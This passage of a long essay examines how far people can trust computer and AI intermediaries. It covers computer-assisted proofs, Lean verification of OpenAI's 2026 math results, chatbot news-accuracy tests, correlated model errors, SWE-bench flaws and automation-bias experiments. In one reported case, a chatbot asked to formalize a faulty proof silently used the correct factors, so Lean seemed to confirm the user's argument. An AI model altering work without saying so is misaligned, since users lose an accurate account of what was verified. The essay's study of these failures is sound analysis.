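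Validation checks only some results directly. People run simulations mostly to learn things they have not measured, so the result they want is usually one nobody has checked.

One objection is that a good record may not carry over to new conditions. If a program has answered 1,000 test cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. But that limit applies only to cases drawn from the same population as the tests, and the calculation gives no limit for cases of a new kind.

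The Norwegian oil platform Sleipner A shows how this can happen. Its builders had already built a series of successful concrete platforms, and its designers used an established program to calculate the stresses. They divided one joint in the structure too coarsely for the program to represent it well, and so underestimated the shear stress there by about 47%. In August 1991, during a test in a fjord, a wall cracked and the platform sank. A more careful analysis afterwards predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it had failed. The method was sound, but its past success did not show whether the designers had applied it properly to this joint.

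Durán and Formanek can answer that a record is only one of their four sources, and that an expert might have noticed the coarse division. Someone who knows why a simulation has worked also has a better reason to use it on a new case. An engineer who uses it for a taller bridge knows that steel obeys the same laws there. People who trust a language model on a new kind of question usually have much weaker grounds, because nobody can point to a comparable set of laws that explains its earlier successes.

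### A proof too long to read

Even in mathematics, the four-colour theorem raises doubts about whether anyone with enough training can verify a claim directly by reading the proof. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap.

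In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a computer-assisted proof that no map needs five colours. They assumed that some map does and considered the smallest such map. They showed, largely by hand, that it would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than a thousand. They then used a computer to show that it could contain none of them, because any four-colouring of a suitable smaller map would yield a four-colouring of the whole map. The computation took about 1,200 hours.

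Robin Wilson's history, *Four Colours Suffice* (2002), describes a lecture that Haken's son gave on the proof. Listeners over 40 doubted the computer's part, while those under 40 doubted the hundreds of pages of work by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance", argues that the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians count as proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look through all of it and be convinced. Nobody can survey the 1,200 hours of computing in the proof of this theorem, so belief in it depends partly on evidence that the machine and its program work properly. That evidence is empirical, so Tymoczko concludes that at least one theorem is empirical. He imagines a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who at first proves his results but later only announces them. Other Martians come to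 accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko argues that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

One reply is that mathematics already depended on fallible processes. Hume observed in 1739 that no mathematician fully trusts his own new proof at first, and that his confidence grows as he rechecks it and as his friends approve. Other mathematicians approved Kempe's proof, but it turned out to be wrong.

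Tyler Burge gives a more radical answer in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). He grants that a person needs her eyes to read a printout, but thinks they only give her access to the message. On his view, she has a default right to believe the message because she understands it, as he argues people do with testimony, and this right does not rest on statistics about machines. She relies on the computer much as a mathematician working through a long proof relies on his memory of the earlier lines. If Burge is right, knowledge of a theorem proved by computer need not be empirical.

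Burge's link between an intelligible message and reason is easier to defend for this program than for a chatbot, since Appel and Haken designed its steps to preserve truth. But Burge and Tymoczko disagree about the kind of justification people have, and we can't learn from either kind how likely the program was to contain a mistake. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof and soon gave up. In 1997 they published a simpler proof, which used 633 arrangements and still needed a computer.

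In 2005 Georges Gonthier answered both groups of doubters by completing a formal proof, based on the simpler version, in a program called Coq. The proof covered the reasoning that people had done by hand as well as the computer's calculations.

### What a proof assistant checks

Coq, now called Rocq, and Lean are proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs in a formal language. A proof goes through these steps:

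1. Someone writes the theorem in the formal language, with definitions for every term in it.
2. A person, a search program or an AI model writes a proof, usually in fairly large steps.
3. The assistant expands those steps into elementary ones.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the expanded proof and accepts it only if every elementary step follows one of a short list of rules.

One of the rules combines a proof of "if P, then Q" and a proof of P into a proof of Q. The kernel checks that P is exactly the same in both. It does not matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. If an AI model invents a false lemma, the kernel finds no valid steps that lead to it and rejects the proof, however fluent the explanation. The kernel is therefore a far more independent check on the model than a second chatbot would be. To check a proof this way, a person doesn't need to trust the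 model or the much larger part of the proof assistant that expands the steps.

She still has to trust the kernel, and the compiler and hardware that run it. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in "Coq Coq Correct!" (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Running the proof through a second checker written by other people reduces the risk. She also has to check that the proof assumes no extra axioms and contains no unproved placeholders, which Lean marks with "sorry".

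It is harder to establish that the formal statement expresses the theorem people care about. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. One can therefore prove in Lean that the difference of any two natural numbers is never negative, which is false under ordinary subtraction. The kernel cannot detect the mismatch because it has no access to what the author meant. Someone has to check the statement and its definitions directly, though that may mean reading one page instead of hundreds.

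### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Until recently this method was too slow for most mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and published a Lean proof with it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) reports that formalizing the 166-page paper took 17 hours, and very roughly estimates that the same work would take 132,800 hours by hand.

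Some large formalizations have held up well. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that experts concluded it had worked. The company Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way. They were minor and correctable. But a paper from Meta in May, which claimed to formalize 26 textbooks, was full of errors.

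On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems posed to the model. It also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results could contain issues. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model had formalized every argument in an earlier batch of results.

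OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, a figure closer to a minimum than to an error rate because specialists had hardly begun to read the rest.

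According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean verification, and he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

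For the results that do have Lean proofs, the main open question is whether the formal statements match the original problems. Nobody had confirmed this when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, and nobody seems to have published an audit of the whole collection since.

Even when the statement is right, a Lean proof may not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. When *x* is at least −1, *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of this that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors instead without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A user could wrongly take this as confirmation of the argument she had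 submitted.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. To bound the derivatives of one function, a lemma in the paper needs four more derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and its proof takes a different route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. A mathematician can rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but has to check the paper's lemma separately before reusing it.

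OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has led to a dispute over whether its model proved the right statement. OpenAI said on 26 October that the model had proved that the theory exists, which is part of another prize problem, and a group of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the physicist Peter Woit's blog, points out that the official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. He is a hostile critic, but if he is right, the code could be free of errors and still not meet the prize's requirements. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the physicists' assessments of this result mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. That check would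 not catch the fault he alleges, because the written claims could also fall short of what the problem requires.

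## When errors are systematic and shared

The argument against intermediaries needs its fifth premise, that errors do not cancel out over many cases, to turn single mistakes into a lasting disadvantage. Errors can persist in this way for four different reasons:

- They lean one way, so the average of many answers is off in the same direction.
- Many users receive the same error, so they cannot correct one another.
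- Different systems make the same error, so a second opinion does not expose it.
- Wrong answers look like right ones, so readers cannot pick them out and discard them.

A source can have any of these faults without the others. The error in a bathroom scale that reads two kilos low is systematic, but it affects only one household. A misprinted number in a telephone directory misleads everyone who dials it, but the first call reveals the mistake.

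### How often chatbots are wrong

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of chatbots on news. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers they graded. (ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both old models by now.)

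The 45% covers answers with any significant issue, not only false ones. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the links were missing or did not support the claims, or the sourcing had some other serious fault. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, including misquotation. Gemini did worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. But it did best on factual accuracy, excluding quotations. Journalists found significant factual errors in 14% of its answers, compared with 16–20% for the other three assistants.

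Even the 20% does not measure how often people get errors in ordinary use. The researchers kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something, asked each one equally often, and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The questions did come from real searches, and the researchers did not choose them to trip up the assistants.

How often a user encounters errors depends heavily on the mix of questions they ask. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Someone who asks both kinds of question equally often would encounter such issues in more than a quarter of answers, compared with 13% for someone who asks nine easy questions for every hard one.

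Newer tests give very different rates, partly because they measure different things. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and published its results in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Long answers had more chances to fail because a single error was enough to count. I would treat the figure with caution, since Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model and Anthropic asked to review the underlying data.

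The British fact-checking charity Full Fact drew a milder conclusion from a test in the summer of 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The chatbots were accurate on many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. They did worse when rules differed between the four nations of the UK, and several gave one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere.

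None of these tests shows whether people would have done better without a chatbot. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, compared six chatbots with four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). They wrote 30 questions around falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled.

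In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information, so the test compares what users would see, not what they would believe. Google objected that such queries are rare, which is a fair point about the rates but doesn't explain why chatbots did better than search engines on the same questions.

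### Errors that lean one way

Out-of-date answers are the clearest case of errors that fall in the same direction. One of Full Fact's questions was how much money asylum seekers receive. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, says that several chatbots quoted £8.86 a week, although £9.95 had replaced that rate in June 2025. Gemini and Claude presented the old rate as current in some of their answers. The average of a mix of £8.86 and £9.95 answers is always below £9.95, however many answers a person collects. The same problem affects any amount that keeps rising, because old figures for it are too low.

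Other mistakes in the same test had no such pattern. On 4 August, Gemini gave a figure of 12,210 for migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August, so the figure wrongly included one day of August. Most of the models gave correct figures, so a person who asked another model would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

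The language of a question can also bias the answer. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders. The answers were more favourable in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Someone who asks several chatbots in Chinese may therefore get answers biased in the same direction.

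Forum AI reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. If its grading is sound, a person who uses only Grok or only Claude would miss a disagreement that someone who consults both would at least see.

### The same error for many users

In 2024 two NASA astronauts went to the International Space Station for a planned eight days but stayed for more than nine months because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. When Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked Gemini why astronauts had been stuck in space, it rejected the premise in both languages and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction films. Two users comparing these answers would have found that they agreed. But this was one of the easier questions in the EBU test. Only 16% of the four assistants' answers to it had a significant issue other than sourcing, so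 most people who asked would have got an adequate answer.

Chatbots' answers also vary from day to day, which makes some errors less widely shared. Full Fact asked chatbots when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. A user who asks again on another day may catch this mistake.

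Sharing an error does not change how many people are wrong on average. Suppose a million people each ask a source the same yes/no question, and every source is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 50,000 people get a wrong answer. If everyone uses the same source, all million are wrong on 5% of such questions and nobody is wrong on the rest, which also averages 50,000 per question.

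Whether errors are independent or shared matters when people pool their answers. If a million people each had a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, a majority vote would almost always be right. If they all relied on the same source, the vote would be right only 95% of the time. A man who looks up the dose of his own tablets runs the same risk in both cases, but voters, juries and markets lose some of the accuracy they would otherwise gain from combining many people's judgments.

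### The same error from different systems

In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope when broadcasters questioned them for the EBU test. One example cannot show how common such shared errors are. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

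On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

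Later evidence fits this pattern. Manrique and colleagues' 2026 figure for Colombian law, also from questions with three wrong options, was 87%, but it can't show that overlap is growing because the models and questions were different. Benchmark errors may also explain some of the agreement. When an answer key is wrong, models that give the correct answer are all marked wrong, and this happens most often to accurate models.

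There is a simple formula for how much correlated opinions are worth. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. This correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The average of *m* independent sources would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

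*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones.

| Sources consulted | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many sources a person adds, the effective number of independent sources never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 25 bathroom scales whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts a typical error of one kilo to about 0.8 kilos, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. Any bias shared by all the scales adds further error, because the correlation measures only how their errors vary together.

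The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, not to votes, and the 60% match on the leaderboard is not a value of ρ. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation in another experiment, where 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions and a model's error was the gap between its score and a human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make the 20 models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This correlation probably overstates the overlap, because any mistake in the human rating shifts every model's measured error at once.

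### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions. Both are wrong on 12% of the set instead of 4%, and in 60% of those cases they pick the same wrong option. An answer they agree on is then right 91% of the time.

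Agreement still helps, at 91% compared with 80%. But a user who assumes independence will expect one shared answer in 50 to be wrong, when the true figure is one in 11. The leaderboard results cover only part of this problem, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong option but not how often they fail on the same question.

The sources a chatbot cites can mislead in the same way. NPR notes that networks of pro-Kremlin outlets publish large numbers of articles, and that at least one such site has published more since propagandists began using generative AI. Five links to sites that copied the same invented story count as one source. Hadith critics dealt with this problem by counting the narrators at the narrowest point of a chain, but a reader who sees five links usually doesn't know where that point is.

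### Whether monoculture makes decisions worse

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can hire worse people overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any employer's own judgment. Employers who judge separately make different mistakes, so one may hire a good candidate whom another underrated. If they all use one ranking, they all underrate the same candidates.

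Kim and colleagues tested this idea by simulating employers that use language models to rank real résumés. In one simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This gap doesn't prove that the models were at fault, because 20 firms that judged applicants perfectly would all have rejected the same three-quarters.

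In a second, more informative simulation, each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used a single model, they were least likely to hire the applicants whom humans had rated highest. They did best with the newest models from five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when every firm used the same model, because those it rated highly had several offers to choose from.

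So monoculture can do harm, but replacing an accurate shared system with several worse ones could easily do more. It also matters who is harmed, because the average applicant in the simulation gained even though an applicant whom the shared model underrated lost every interview at once.

### Wrong answers that look like right ones

A chatbot could reveal its weak spots by declining to answer, but the assistants in the EBU test refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. Several broadcasters also complained that the assistants rarely expressed doubt. According to TRT Haber, Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the answers in his charity's test came in the same confident tone whether they were correct, out of date or about something that had not happened yet.

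Forum AI also claims that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If so, readers who judge accuracy by polish would tend to trust the wrong answers. But polished answers may just be longer, and so contain more claims that could be wrong. Forum AI would have to compare errors per claim to rule this out.

Some wrong answers contain clues that they are wrong. Copilot named Francis as the current pope but also gave the date of his death, a contradiction an attentive reader could have spotted. ChatGPT's answer didn't contradict itself, but one of its links led to a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. The EBU journalists were looking for errors, so their test doesn't show how many ordinary readers would miss.

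### Automated checkers with faults of their own

Programmers usually check code by running tests on it. A test program shares no training with the model that wrote the code, so its mistakes should have different causes from the model's. AI companies have used this kind of check to compare their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that each describe a fault in a real Python project. The model writes a fix, and a program runs tests on it that the model has not seen. The fix counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

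In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified and remove those with unfair tests, but many unfair tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

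The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the problems audited, was tests that required the fix to be written in a particular way. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked things that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single issue, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

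OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%, or 82 of 500 problems. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, and faulty tests may account for many of them.

A faulty test consistently lowers scores because it rejects the same correct fix every time. Averaging 64 attempts doesn't remove the error, and every company that uses the benchmark is affected by it. Memorization raises scores. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some of the published problems or fixes. A model that has memorized the original fix may use the function name that the hidden tests require, so it can pass where a model that solved the problem without memorization would fail.

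A language model used as a checker can also misjudge answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues had strong models mark other models' answers on one of the leaderboards. These judges overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and underrated more accurate models, because they could not credit right answers that differed from their own.

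### Shared errors in books, newspapers and expert opinion

People shared errors long before they used chatbots. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks repeated the number for three decades. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected it to 46 in 1956, using better methods of preparing cells. A student who consulted ten textbooks in 1950 would have found the same wrong number in all of them. Newspapers that print the same agency report also repeat its mistakes. The fifth premise is therefore partly true of both chatbots and the sources they replace, so it isn't enough to show that people are worse off with a chatbot.

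A widely used source also has the advantage that its owner can correct it once for everyone, which is much faster than reprinting every biology textbook. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries for which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google had also updated some of its answers by the time NPR published.

These repairs were narrow, however. Microsoft removed the summaries for the reported queries but may not have fixed whatever produced them, and a person who words the question differently may still get a false answer. Removing a summary also does not alert people who have already read it to the error. The EBU concedes that all news organisations make mistakes like the ones it found, but argues that they have procedures for acknowledging and correcting them, and that AI companies should be accountable in the same way.

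Central correction also depends on someone noticing the error, and a shared error produces fewer disagreements that would prompt anyone to check. NPR found the failures in Bing's summaries by comparing them with fact-checks that NewsGuard had prepared separately. For most questions people ask a chatbot, no such fact-check exists.

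## How well people's trust tracks the accuracy of AI answers

When no fact-check exists, the person who receives an answer has to decide alone whether to accept it. To decide well, she needs to know how often the source is right and have some way to tell which of its answers are wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three accountants put the same 100 tax questions to a chatbot, which answers 90 correctly. Working alone, each accountant would get 60 right.

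Anna accepts every answer and ends up with 90 right. Ben wants to be more careful, so he picks ten answers at random, rejects them and works those questions out himself. On average, nine of those ten answers were already right. He keeps 81 right answers from the chatbot, adds six of his own and ends up with 87. Clara rejects eight of the ten wrong answers and, by mistake, five of the 90 right ones. She keeps 85 right answers and gets about eight of her 13 replacements right, which makes about 93. (This assumes that the accountants do as well on the questions the chatbot gets wrong as on the rest, which is optimistic if those are the hard ones.)

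All three may say in a survey that they trust the chatbot 90%. They would then be perfectly calibrated, meaning that they expect the chatbot to be right as often as it actually is. But only Clara shows discrimination, the ability to tell which of a source's answers are right. Her survey answer would be the same as Ben's, even though he would have done better to accept everything the chatbot said.

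An accountant gains an average of 0.6 right answers by rejecting a wrong answer and loses 0.4 by rejecting a right one. Clara gains 4.8 from the eight wrong answers she rejects, so she could mistakenly reject up to 12 right ones and still do at least as well as Anna. If the chatbot were right 99 times in 100, catching its one error would gain only 0.6, and mistakenly rejecting two right answers would lose 0.8.

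Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For people who only accept or reject answers, the AUC is the average of the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject. Clara accepts 94% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, so she scores 0.87. Anna and Ben both score 0.5.

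### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Psychologists studied these problems in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, or relying on automation too much, from disuse, or neglecting it. Disuse occurs, for example, when operators switch off an alarm because it has given too many false warnings. Researchers now usually call the two errors overreliance and underreliance.

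Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996 for people's tendency to let an automated cue replace their own search for information. It leads to errors of omission, where someone misses a fault because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than as much trust as possible. They also distinguished the calibration of trust from its "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's ability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines appropriate reliance more strictly, as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Anna does not meet that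 standard, but if nothing in the answers would let her spot the wrong ones, accepting them all is the best she can do.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran the best-known recent experiments on this subject, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

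Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same page as the puzzle, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It included a short explanation each time. The three studies and a small extra online sample included 1,372 people in total.

In Study 1, 121 people in a laboratory worked without AI and 238 had the assistant. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which people delegate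 part of a task but keep thinking about it.

Some of the people who followed the assistant's wrong answers would have given them anyway, because they were the answers that intuition suggests. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) accounts for this, where the data allow, by counting acceptance only when a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Shaw and Nave did not collect first answers, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. Across all puzzles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. If it made a difference only on the 52.8% of puzzles where people consulted the assistant, it lowered accuracy there by about 27 points. So for every 100 wrong answers that people received, they followed about 80, and about 27 kept them from solving a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

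Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents the 25-point gain and 15-point loss as results for people who consulted the assistant. But those figures include puzzles on which people did not consult it, so the effect of consulting it was larger.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of that increase was justified, because people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 45.8% for those without it. But confidence rose by about 12 points and accuracy by only about five. People who had received more of the wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

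People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI consulted the assistant more often and followed more of its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the assistant and allowed about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one puzzle without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Without a time limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. People with a correct assistant and a time limit therefore did better than people with neither. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people worse at choosing which answers to follow.

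In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, with 450 people, about half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of all answers. Because the study combined payment with feedback, it can't show which helped.

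Motivated people also gained less from the assistant. Those given payment and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles without AI and 63.3% with it, while the control group solved 42.4% without it and 49.6% with it. The assistant was right half the time, so it was little help to people who could solve nearly two-thirds of the puzzles alone.

In Study 3, people also rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their ratings were about the same whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong. Even so, each additional ten points of confidence was associated with 22% higher odds that the person's own answer was correct.

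Across all the studies combined, people who received a wrong answer from the AI adopted it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. In another 19.7% they rejected it and solved the puzzle, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. The classification relies only on the final answer, so someone who thought hard but fell for the same tempting mistake also counts as having surrendered.

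### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but a careful person may also decline to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

Everyone answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably get them wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. For example, its answer for Monica's vehicle was a Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

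In Study 1a, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers used prerecorded answers in Study 1b. In that study, people suspended judgment on 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The next experiment asked participants to rate their confidence and gave some of them a financial stake: they earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Among participants without this stake, those with AI got 10% of the questions right and reported an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, while those without AI got 28% right and reported 29.6. The AI group tried to answer more questions but got fewer right, so the model's answers must have replaced some correct answers that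 people would have given on their own.

In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question and dropped the confidence rating, which might have encouraged guessing. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Study | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
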